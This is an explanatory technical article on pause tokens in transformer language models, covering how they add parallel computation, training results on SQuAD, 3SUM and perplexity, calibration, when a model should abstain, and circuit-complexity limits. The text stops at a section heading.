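# Pause tokens and whether transformers can learn to withhold an answer when uncertain

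## How a transformer produces an answer, and what it means to withhold one

A pause token is an extra input symbol with no content. Developers place one or more after a question, and a transformer (the neural network design behind today's large language models) processes them like any other input before anyone reads its answer. The purpose is to let the network do more computation on the question than the question's length alone would allow. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained language models to use these tokens and named them in *Think Before You Speak*.

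Delaying an answer and declining to give one require different abilities, though they can look the same from outside because no answer has arrived in either case. A model makes good use of a delay when it turns the extra computation into a better answer. Declining well requires some estimate of whether the answer would be right, and that estimate has to affect the model's output. The design of a transformer doesn't guarantee that a model that uses extra steps well also represents which answers it should withhold.

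### From text to a next-token distribution

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. DEEPSEEK, for example, can split into D, EEP, SEE and K. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

Each token occupies one position in the input. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes a question to which the answer is Oasis. Slightly reworded, it is "Which famous band gave its first concert at the Boardwalk club?" Suppose this question is 12 tokens long. The model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, adds information about the token's position, and passes the 12 vectors through a stack of layers.

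A layer does two things at every position. Attention compares the vector there with the vectors at the same and earlier positions, and brings in a weighted mix of what they hold. A feedforward network then transforms the result at that position alone. Leaving out some normalization steps, the layer computes at position k:

a = v_k + Attention(v_1, …, v_k)

new v_k = a + Feedforward(a)

Both lines add to the existing vector, so the vector at a position is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes this sum as the token's starting vector plus the output of every component so far.

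In a decoder-only transformer, the kind most chatbots use, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The vector at "Boardwalk" therefore contains no information about "club", and only the last position, the question mark, has access to the whole question. After the top layer, the model converts the vector at that last position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The surrounding program picks a token, perhaps "Oasis", appends it to the input, and runs the network again to get the next one.

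The program always takes some token at each step of this loop, so a model can decline to answer only by producing words that decline, such as "I don't know." The program picks the "I" that opens that sentence from the same probability distribution that includes "Oasis" and every other band.

Training adjusts the network to lower its next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. The exponential of that average is the perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. *Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a perplexity of 10.67 on web text for Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, after ordinary fine-tuning. On a transcript of fair coin tosses, no amount of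 training could bring the expected perplexity below 2.

### Width and depth

Before predicting what follows a question of K tokens, a model with L layers computes K vectors in each layer, or K × L in all. The Boardwalk question has 12 tokens, so a model with 32 layers, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, computes 384 vectors. Goyal and colleagues regard this limit on the number of vectors as arbitrary, and a short question can indeed be harder than a long one.

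Appending M pause tokens makes the model compute K + M vectors per layer before it starts its answer. Ten pauses after the Boardwalk question raise the count from 12 to 22 per layer, and from 384 to 704 across all layers. Each added vector can attend to the question differently, and the last position can use the results from the others. The pauses add no facts, because in the billion-parameter model that Goyal and colleagues trained, the pause token added only one vector of 1,024 numbers, far too little to store anything of interest about the world.

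Adding pause tokens leaves the number of layers at 32. Galashov and colleagues describe this as increasing the model's width but not its depth. Width is the number of positions the hardware can compute in parallel, and depth is the number of computations that must happen one after another. All ten pause vectors in layer 5 depend on layer 4 and can be computed together, but their contents can reach the answer only through the layers above. Running some layers repeatedly would add depth, but each run would have to wait for the previous one. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning and reads it back, also adds serial steps, because each written token carries the result of a full pass back to the first layer. A pause token can't do this because it is the same symbol every time.

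### Four things a model can do with a question

Suppose someone asks the model the Boardwalk question. The model *commits* if it gives a substantive answer, such as "Oasis" or "The Smiths", whether or not the answer is correct. It *delays* if it takes further steps while an answer is still due, for example by outputting ten pause tokens before naming a band. It *abstains* if it finishes without naming a band and instead outputs "I don't know" or something similar.

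The remaining act is to *abandon* an answer, which means dropping one that the model favoured earlier. Suppose "The Smiths" was ahead, either in the model's written reasoning or in its internal vectors, and the model then dropped it for Oasis or for no answer at all. In the second case the model also abstains, though many abstentions involve no earlier favourite.

Research papers do not always distinguish these terms. Galashov and colleagues train a model to emit a "don't know" output when it needs another step, and they write that the model then "abstains". By the definitions here it delays, because their method sets the probability of that output to zero at the last permitted step, and the model has to produce a token.

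### Random, missing, or not yet worked out

Whether a delay helps depends on why the model is uncertain. Uncertainty is called aleatoric when the outcome itself is random. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin toss, where no further context or training data could improve on a prediction of 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if known, and in three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the real date is in autumn.

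An answer can also be uncertain because nobody has worked it out yet, even though it follows from what is already known. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) contrasts the result of an unseen coin toss, which no amount of thinking in isolation can reveal, with the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π, which thinking can settle. Of these kinds of uncertainty, this is the only one that more steps can resolve, so pauses, which add only steps, can help only here.

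Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, put the point about missing knowledge as a theorem. Whatever a fixed model computes after training is a function of the question, its parameters and chance. Its output therefore cannot carry more information about the true answer than the parameters hold. If they hold an amount I of information about an answer that was equally likely to be any of m candidates, the chance of error is at least

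1 − (I + log 2) / log m.

For a birthday absent from the training data, I is 0 and m is 365, and the bound gives an error rate of at least 88%. (The bound is loose, since blind guessing fails 99.7% of the time.) More reasoning changes neither I nor m. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5-mini on hard research questions. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without the tool, accuracy did not change when the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and wrong answers increased.

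The theorem's distinction is less clear in actual models, because a fact can be stored in the parameters and still take computation to retrieve. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the written reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning switched off. A single "Let me think." helped less, so some of the gain came from the longer computation. A wrong answer without reasoning therefore does not always mean that the model lacks the fact.

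It remains unsettled how often models store facts they cannot recall directly. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if it could also answer four differently framed questions. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite for 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. Five open models left 67–93% of them unknown, depending on the model and the language, and reasoning raised the known share for Gemma-4-12B in Arabic only from 6.5% to 9.0%.

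Obscure facts and smaller models probably explain much of that gap, but the methods also differ. Aijaz and colleagues labelled a fact unknown when fewer than a quarter of eight sampled answers to the question alone were right. Some of those facts might have passed the passage-completion test. They reply that 91–98% of the unknown facts appeared in none of the eight samples, which is good evidence that the facts are hard to retrieve but weaker evidence that the model lacks them.

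### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, for some threshold t between 0 and 1. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering earns on average

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t).

That is positive exactly when p exceeds t, so the model should answer above the threshold and abstain below it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits the rule to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should refuse to classify.

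If t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 for this threshold.) If the model has a 60% chance of being right about Oasis, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. At 80%, answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. The later journal article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows that giving t points for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive. Most people find this version easier to follow, since a model that gets 75% credit for abstaining should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

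Ordinary accuracy is the case t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty and a guess can never lower the score. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers nearly everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

The arithmetic is simple, but Moon lists what a model needs to follow the rule: abstaining must be an available reply, the model must compare the threshold with a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and act on it. A high rate of "I don't know" shows only that the first condition is met. Moon stated the rule to 12 versions of small open models. At t = 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20%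 to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold.

### Calibration, ranking and probes

The rule requires the model to be calibrated, which means that among the answers to which it assigns probability p, about a fraction p are right. The usual comparison, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician Dawid, is with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

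Calibration is different from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model would get 60 out of 100 questions right. If it reports 60% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which to answer. At t = 0.75 it answers none and scores 0. If it instead reports 99% on each right answer and 95% on each wrong one, it is badly overconfident, so it answers everything and scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60. But it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so anyone with a few graded examples could move the cut-off to 97% and raise the score to +60. Moving the cut-off can't help the model that always reports 60%, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

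The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a score places a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The constant 60% score gets 0.5, and the overconfident model gets 1.

The score can come from the model's internal vectors instead of anything it writes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from those vectors. Aijaz and colleagues trained a linear probe on the vector at the last token of each question, before the model had generated anything, to separate questions the model could answer from questions it had failed in all eight attempts. At the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.953. Classifiers that saw only the question's length reached at most 0.58, and those that saw only the topic's popularity reached at most 0.60, so the probe was using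 more than these surface cues. However, the researchers left out facts that the model gets right only some of the time, which made the task easier.

A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract the information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B generated an admission of ignorance for 51.5% of the facts it lacked when the question was in Arabic, and for 5.0% when it was in English.

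## Training a model to use pause tokens

A transformer trained only on ordinary text gains nothing from meaningless symbols placed before its answer. Goyal and colleagues added 10 or 50 full stops to the input of a normally trained model, and its accuracy did not improve. They argued that a model has to learn what the extra positions are for. Because a full stop already has another use, they created a new token with its own trainable vector and put it into the training text.

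### The method

Their method has three stages.

1. In pretraining, a program inserts pauses at random places in ordinary text until they make up 10% of each 2,048-token training sequence, and cuts off the text that no longer fits. The model predicts each next token as usual, but the loss leaves out every prediction whose correct answer is a pause.
2. In fine-tuning, which is shorter training on one task, the program appends a fixed number of pauses to every question. The loss covers only the tokens of the answer.
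3. In use, the program again appends a fixed number of pauses, ignores the network's output until the last one, and reads the answer from there.

If x_1, …, x_n is a training sequence with its pauses in place, the pretraining loss is

L = − Σ log p(x_{k+1} | x_1, …, x_k),

where the sum runs over every k for which x_{k+1} is not a pause. Take the sentence "Oasis played the Boardwalk", count each word as one token, and write P for a pause. Suppose two pauses land before the last word.

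| Position | Input token | Next token | Counted in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oasis | played | yes |
| 2 | played | the | yes |
| 3 | the | P | no |
| 4 | P | P | no |
| 5 | P | Boardwalk | yes |

Three terms remain in the loss, the same number as without pauses, and only the last has changed. The model now predicts "Boardwalk" from the second pause instead of from "the", and it can use two more vectors in every layer. If these vectors raised the probability of "Boardwalk" from 2% to 4%, that term would fall from 3.91 to 3.22. Training adjusts the pause token's vector and the rest of the network to lower the loss, so the model learns to use the pause positions for computation that helps later predictions.

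The fine-tuning loss for an answer t_1, …, t_T after M pauses is

L = − Σ log p(t_{k+1} | question, M pauses, t_1, …, t_k), for k from 0 to T − 1.

For the Boardwalk question with ten pauses, and treating the answer as one token, this is just −log p(Oasis | question, ten pauses).

Neither loss rewards the model for producing a pause, so it never learns to produce one. Goyal and colleagues intended this, since they considered predicting pauses a pointless distraction. The developer sets the number of pauses for each task, and every question in that task gets the same delay, however easy it is. The method also doesn't teach the model when to abstain.

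### The 2023 experiment

Goyal and colleagues trained models of 1 billion and 130 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of C4, a collection of English web text. Pauses counted towards the 200 billion, so the pause-trained models saw 10% less real text than the standard ones. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, with and without pauses, which gave four combinations of standard and pause training. They tried 10 and 50 pauses in fine-tuning and reported the better result.

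These are the scores of the 1-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Task | No pauses | Pauses in fine-tuning only | Pauses in pretraining only | Pauses in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (recall of facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a long passage) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
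| WebQuestions (recall of facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choose the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

With pauses in both stages, the model improved on eight of the nine tasks. The largest gain by far was on SQuAD, where the abstract reports 18 points, though the averages in the results differ by 19.5. The score on CommonsenseQA rose by about 8 points. Goyal and colleagues suspect that pauses help with questions about a passage because the added vectors can attend to different parts of it.

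Some of the other gains are too small to mean much. Each score is an average over five fine-tuning runs. On GSM8K, the standard deviation across those runs was 0.5 points without pauses and 0.9 with them, and the gain was only about one point. All five runs also started from the same pretrained model, so they don't show how much the results would change with another pretraining run. The SQuAD gain is large enough that this is a minor concern.

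The column for models with pauses only in pretraining shows whether the gains came from a better pretrained model or from the extra computation while answering. If pretraining were the cause, the gains should remain without pauses in fine-tuning and use. On SQuAD most of the gain disappeared, with a score of 38.4% without those pauses and 55.9% with them. Only CoQA and PhysicalIQA showed clear gains from pause-pretraining alone, so for most tasks the model was using the extra computation while it answered.

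The 130-million-parameter model improved on six tasks, but its SQuAD score did not rise. This was surprising, since a small network would seem to need extra computation the most. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that a small model has too few parameters to carry out many different computations, so additional positions let it compute little that is new.

### How many pauses, and where

More pauses did not always help. On GSM8K, the larger model scored highest with 10 pauses, and with 50 it scored almost as low as with none. On SQuAD, 50 pauses worked better than 10. The researchers suggest that beyond some number the pauses overwhelm the attention mechanism, but they did not test this.

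Goyal and colleagues also tried placing the pauses before the question. They let their models attend in both directions within the question during fine-tuning and use, so pauses at the front had access to it. In a model that reads strictly from left to right, those pauses would compute the same thing whatever the question was. Pauses at the front raised the SQuAD score from 36.4% to 44.0%, while pauses at the end raised it to 55.9%. On CommonsenseQA, the placement made almost no difference.

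A model trained with 10 pauses still worked reasonably well with anything from 5 to 25. It still beat the standard model with half the trained number of pauses, and it got worse with more than the trained number. For the model with pauses in both stages, Goyal and colleagues write that giving an immediate answer "breaks its performance spectacularly", although two pauses were enough for reasonable behaviour. One likely reason is that fine-tuning never applied a loss to an answer that began straight after the question. A developer therefore can't simply remove the pauses when time is short.

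Pauses add a modest amount of computation at inference. For a 100-token prompt, Goyal and colleagues calculate that ten pauses require about as much arithmetic as adding two layers to their 24-layer model. They argue that a 10% larger network would not normally gain 18 points on SQuAD.

### Whether pretraining is needed

Pretraining is the expensive part, and most developers start from a model that somebody else has already trained. The relevant results for them are those with pauses added only in fine-tuning, where performance improved on about five tasks, mostly by a little, and got worse on GSM8K and WebQuestions. Goyal and colleagues concluded that pause-pretraining appears to be crucial. They conjectured that standard pretraining makes a model "quick", meaning that it learns to finish its computation without delay, and that this is hard to undo.

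Galashov and colleagues later trained a model to benefit from fixed pauses through fine-tuning alone. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on C4 and read each prediction after the last pause, as Goyal and colleagues had done. Perplexity fell from 10.670 without pauses to 10.512 with one pause per token, 10.422 with two and 10.359 with three. When they repeated runs with the training data in a different order, perplexity differed by at most 0.002.

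Galashov and colleagues had made three changes to the method. They gave the first, second and third pause in a row each its own vector, so the network could distinguish the steps. They gave all pauses in a row the same position information, so a longer run of pauses didn't push the real words further apart. They also put pauses after every token of the text, whereas Goyal and colleagues had inserted them at random. Galashov and colleagues offer these changes as a possible explanation for the different outcome, but did not test them one at a time.

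The amount of training could matter just as much. They fine-tuned on about 13 billion tokens of general web text (6.4 million sequences of 2,048 real tokens), which is much closer to a second round of pretraining than to fine-tuning on a few thousand mathematics problems. The result refutes the claim that a model must be trained with pauses from the start, but it leaves open whether brief fine-tuning on one task is enough.

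The benefit carried over to some tests. After the same web-text training, the three-pause model scored 52.7% on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, and the model without pauses scored 49.2%. After further training on GSM8K, they scored 53.2% and 47.6% on that task. Both stayed at about 25% on HellaSwag, the score expected from guessing among its four options.

A stricter comparison gives the model without pauses four times as much real text, so that both models use the same amount of computation. For Gemma3-4B, the additional text didn't help (perplexity 10.694), so the pauses were clearly the better use of the computation. For the smaller Gemma1-2B, the additional text worked slightly better, lowering perplexity from 12.173 to 11.953, compared with 11.983 for three pauses.

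Introducing pause tokens in pretraining still seems to work better than adding them in fine-tuning. When Galashov and colleagues trained Gemma1-2B from scratch, three pauses cut perplexity by 3.0%, from 12.893 to 12.500. When they added pauses in fine-tuning instead, the same model improved by 1.6%.

In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on mathematics and on code. Placing pauses between the question and the answer, as Goyal and colleagues did, lowered the average score by 0.9 points in mathematics and raised it by 1.4 in code compared with ordinary fine-tuning, a mixed result like that of 2023. Both averages rose by 2.5 points when the researchers instead placed the pauses inside the training answers, at the boundaries between reasoning steps, and left them out of the loss. Across six models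 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the gains in mathematics ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 points.

Those mathematics averages need some caution because they weight five tests equally, and one of them, AMC23, has only 40 problems. Four more correct answers on AMC23 account for 2.0 of the 2.5 points that Qwen3-1.7B gained. Its average gain on the other four tests was 0.6 points. Without AMC23, the loss with appended pauses grows from 0.9 points to 1.7. The 2.5-point gain in code doesn't depend on such a small test.

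Kim and colleagues argue that pauses change how fine-tuning affects the network, and in particular that fine-tuning with pauses overwrites less of its earlier learning. They do not think their gains come mainly from extra computation when the model answers. In one experiment, a small transformer learned one set of rules for generating number sequences and then a second set. It learned the second set equally well with or without pauses, but its loss on the first set ended near 1.5 with pauses and near 6 without them.

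Another experiment examined the vector at the full stop that ends a reasoning step. The model normally has to use this vector to predict the first word of the next step, but not when a pause follows the full stop. With the pause, a linear probe could read the step's numerical answer from the vector 28% of the time, compared with 13% after ordinary fine-tuning. Apparently, the vector has more room for other information when the model doesn't need it to predict the next word.

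### Two jobs for one vector

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) is based on the same idea. In a standard transformer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at each position, and later positions read the same vector through attention for information about what came before. At the word "Boardwalk" in "the Boardwalk club", predicting the next token requires information about which word is likely to follow, such as "club", whereas naming the band later requires information about the Boardwalk itself.

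Training pulls the vector in both directions. If ℓ_j is the loss on the prediction made at position j, and ∇_i is the gradient that reaches the network through position i, then position i contributes

∇_i ℓ_i + Σ ∇_i ℓ_j, with the sum over all later positions j > i.

The first term improves the immediate prediction, and the sum improves what the position stores for later. The hypothesis is that the two interfere, and that a network would do better if it computed the prediction and the stored information in separate vectors.

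To test it, Monea and colleagues inserted a "predict" token after every real token and applied the loss only at the predict tokens. All later positions can attend to the real tokens, but only the next 64 can attend to a given predict token before it is dropped from memory. In effect, the model pauses once after every token, using the pause to make its prediction and the real token to store information for later positions.

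They trained models with 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. Separation lowered the loss by 0.042 nats in the smallest model and 0.068 in the largest. A nat is the unit of loss under the natural logarithm, and a drop of 0.01 nats lowers perplexity by about 1%. Average accuracy on five tests rose by 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points. Training took 1.7 to 2 times as much arithmetic per token, and generating text was 6–10% slower.

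The improvement could come simply from the extra step of computation. To test this, Monea and colleagues trained a version with the same added step but no separation, in which the inserted token both made the prediction and kept the record. This control improved on the standard model by 0.021 nats at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest, which is half of the full gain in the smallest model and about 70% in the largest. Separation therefore adds something, but the researchers call it the key component, which seems too strong for the larger models, where most of the benefit came from the extra step.

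Another control kept both tokens in memory permanently, much as in the one-pause training of Galashov and colleagues. It needed nearly twice the memory and still had a higher loss than the separated model at every size.

Whether separation is worth the computation depends on the training budget. At small budgets, a standard transformer of the best size did better than separation. The two performed equally well at about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, and separation was ahead by 0.005 nats at the largest budget for which the researchers report both.

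### A pause that adds no position

Most of the added computation is in training, and two groups have looked for a design that needs less. Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, call theirs a free pause token. The network first processes the text normally. At every layer, each position produces a key, which attention uses to match it with other positions, and a value, which attention passes to them. A second stream then runs through the same layers with the same parameters. It starts from one learned vector at every position, reads the first stream's keys and values, and makes the prediction. It produces no keys or values, so nothing else in the network can read it.

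An ordinary pause makes the input longer and takes up memory. A free pause adds computation without doing either, because its second stream uses the positions that are already there. The model processes the two streams together when it generates text, and Langford and colleagues measured a delay of about 1% per token. The hardware usually has spare arithmetic capacity when it generates text for only a few users at a time. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2026) describes a similar second branch that leaves the main one unchanged.

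Langford and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and the free pause lowered its loss by 0.028 nats, from 2.8957 to 2.8673. Galashov and colleagues got a similar improvement from three pauses per token in fine-tuning, which lowered perplexity from 10.670 to 10.359, equivalent to 0.030 nats. The models and texts differ, so the match may be a coincidence.

Training took 1.57 times as long. To reduce the training time, the researchers trained a standard model first and switched on the second stream partway through, which is possible because the only new parameter is the stream's starting vector. The last column compares each version with a standard model trained for the same amount of time on more text.

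| Second stream active for | Final loss | Training time | Difference at equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the run | 2.8957 | 1.00× | – |
| The whole run | 2.8673 | 1.57× | −0.005 |
| The last 57.5% | 2.8691 | 1.33× | −0.012 |
| The last 25% | 2.8756 | 1.14× | −0.013 |

The middle option keeps 94% of the gain. In a further change, the two streams shared one feedforward computation, which cut training time to as little as 1.09×, with a gain of about 0.010 nats.

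At equal training time the advantage is small, and it depends partly on how well the hardware handles the second stream. When the models use the same number of arithmetic operations, the version with the stream on throughout training is 0.006 nats worse than the standard model, while the two versions that turn it on later are 0.005 to 0.009 nats better. The pause raised a combined score over 21 tasks from 0.327 to 0.347, but a standard model trained on 50% more text reached 0.348. These results come from one model size and mostly from one training run per version.

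The late starts also bear on the dispute about pretraining. A stream added three quarters of the way through training recovered 71% of the full gain, though it should have been of little use if standard pretraining made a model permanently "quick". Most of the improvement came within about 15 billion tokens of the switch, and Galashov and colleagues had used about 13 billion. Both results suggest that a standard model can learn to use additional computation late if it trains on billions of tokens of general text, which the task-specific fine-tuning of 2023 did not provide.

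## What extra positions let a transformer compute

The gains from pause training don't show which kinds of problems benefit from an empty position. A pause adds parallel work, so it should help when a question breaks up into many small, independent checks, and much less when each step needs the previous step's result. Researchers have tested this on small artificial tasks and proved part of it mathematically.

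### Parallel and sequential work

Pauses add parallel computation (width) but not sequential computation (depth), whereas written reasoning adds depth. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that a transformer's only route from a late layer back to an early one is its chain of thought. If a model with 32 layers works out something useful in layer 30, it has only two layers left to build on that result, however many pauses follow the question. If it writes the result down, all 32 layers of the next pass can build on it. Writing M tokens in a model with L layers therefore allows roughly M × L layers of computation in sequence, or 320 for ten tokens and 32 layers, while M pauses leave the number at L.

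Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count the elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that have to happen one after another. For Gemma 3 1B, they calculate that one pass over T tokens needs at most 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T of these sequential operations. The second term comes from attention, which sums over all T positions, and adding T numbers in pairs takes log₂ T rounds. Ten pauses after the 12-token Boardwalk question would raise this bound from 4,399 to 4,406, while ten written tokens would add ten more passes of about 4,400 operations each. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the depth of open-weight models has grown only slowly in recent years, so newer models face much the same limit.

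### Checking every pair at once

In the 3SUM task, the model has to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to a multiple of 10. With the list 3, 8, 4, 9, one way to do this is to go through the six pairs and look for the third number each pair would need.

| Pair | Sum modulo 10 | Third number needed | Elsewhere in the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8 | 1 | 9 | yes |
| 3, 4 | 7 | 3 | no (the only 3 is in the pair) |
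| 3, 9 | 2 | 8 | yes |
| 8, 4 | 2 | 8 | no (the only 8 is in the pair) |
| 8, 9 | 7 | 3 | yes |
| 4, 9 | 3 | 7 | no |

The answer is yes, because 3 + 8 + 9 = 20. No row of the table depends on another, so a transformer can give each pair its own pause position and fill in all the rows at once. In the first layer, each pause position fetches its two numbers through attention and adds them. In the second, it searches the list for the missing third number. In the third, the last position checks whether any pause position found a match. A list of 12 numbers has 66 pairs, and the same three layers are enough if there are 66 pauses.

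Without pause tokens, the network has to do these checks at the positions that hold the numbers, and earlier positions cannot attend to later ones. Attention also compares positions two at a time, while the number of triples grows with the cube of the list's length (a list of 12 has 220). This suggests that a network of fixed size will fail on a long enough list, though nobody has proved it.

When each entry is a single digit, there are only ten possible values, so a network can count how often each one occurs instead of checking pairs. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) mostly uses entries with several digits and adds them digit by digit without carrying, so that 05 and 75 make 70. Three digits allow 1,000 values, which makes counting much less practical.

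### The 3SUM experiment

Pfau and colleagues trained a small 4-layer, 34-million-parameter version of Meta's Llama model from scratch on 10 million lists. Some versions answered immediately, while others first received a row of dots, roughly as many as the square of the list's length. The researchers call the dots filler tokens, but the model learns to use them in training, so they are pause tokens in the sense used here.

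With six entries of three digits each, the model learned the task with or without dots. With 12 entries, it got 100% right with dots and 66% without, even though the version without dots had trained for five times as many passes over the data. Pfau and colleagues regard 66% as close to chance. A model that wrote out the sum of each pair also reached 100%, so the dots worked as well as written steps on this task. The benefit depended on how hard the lists were, and with only eight entries, a gap appeared once each entry had six digits.

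Pfau and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the network without dots lacks the capacity for the task. That is plausible, but a failure to learn would produce the same gap. They cite a rough calculation by other researchers that a transformer with 10 million parameters could in principle handle lists of up to 10,000 entries, and they reject it as unrealistic for a network that has to learn the task. If so, the failure at 12 entries might also come from training rather than from a limit on what the network can compute. The comparison is also uneven, because half the training examples for the network with dots contained the written pair sums, while the other network saw only final answers.

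A further experiment gives better evidence that the model computes something at the dots. Pfau and colleagues took a model trained on lists of 14 entries with 184 dots, froze all but its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% when 60% of them were available. This fits the pair-by-pair method. Fourteen entries have 91 pairs, so the model had about twice as many dots as it needed. As a control, they repeated the test on lists of ten single digits, which a model can solve without dots, and 2% of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy.

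Pfau and colleagues' other task was to count the pairs in a list that add up to zero. The digits are altered by one of ten random shifts, and only the last input token identifies the shift, so positions added after that token can use this information but earlier ones cannot. They compare this to a long document with the question at the end. The best of five runs reached 93.6% with added tokens, 78.7% without them and 95.1% with written steps. The added tokens were a copy of the shifted list with dots in between, so they were not quite empty, but they gave the model no new information.

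### What the model had to see in training

The results with dots depended on training data in which half of the examples had the correct sum of each pair in place of the dots. Those examples gave the model a correct label at each intermediate position, which researchers call dense supervision. The labels also described a parallel method, since no pair's sum depends on another's.

When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, with no written sums, accuracy on lists of 14 entries stayed at about 71% in all three runs, the same as for a model without any dots. The network had enough positions for the method but did not learn it.

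Another experiment used written steps that a person might find more natural. These steps list the triples whose first digits add up to zero, then check the remaining digits of only those triples. The earlier steps determine what to check next, so separate positions can't do all the steps at once. In eight of nine runs, the model learned nothing from these steps that helped it with dots. In the remaining run, it scored above 95% on lists of ten, but it still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it was barely using them.

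In most reasoning that people write down, each step depends on the one before, so Pfau and colleagues doubt that ordinary text teaches a model to compute on empty tokens. They report that the commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with these tokens than without them.

### Two classes of circuits

Theorists prove general results about transformers by comparing them with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit takes n input bits and produces one output bit. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and its size is the number of gates.

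AC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size in the input length, built from NOT gates and from AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. TC0 has the same limits on depth and size but adds threshold gates, which output 1 when the number of 1s among their inputs passes a set value. Circuits in both classes can get wider as the input grows but not deeper, which makes them a natural match for a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

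The two classes differ on parity, or whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Threshold gates solve it in two layers. In the first layer, gate k outputs 1 if the string has at least k 1s. For the string 10110, which has three, the five gates output 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The second layer adds these with alternating signs, giving 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. The sum is 1 when the number of 1s is odd and 0 when it is even. A fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs an enormous number of gates to do this. Mathematicians have known this since the 1980s, and *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof.

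### What pauses add

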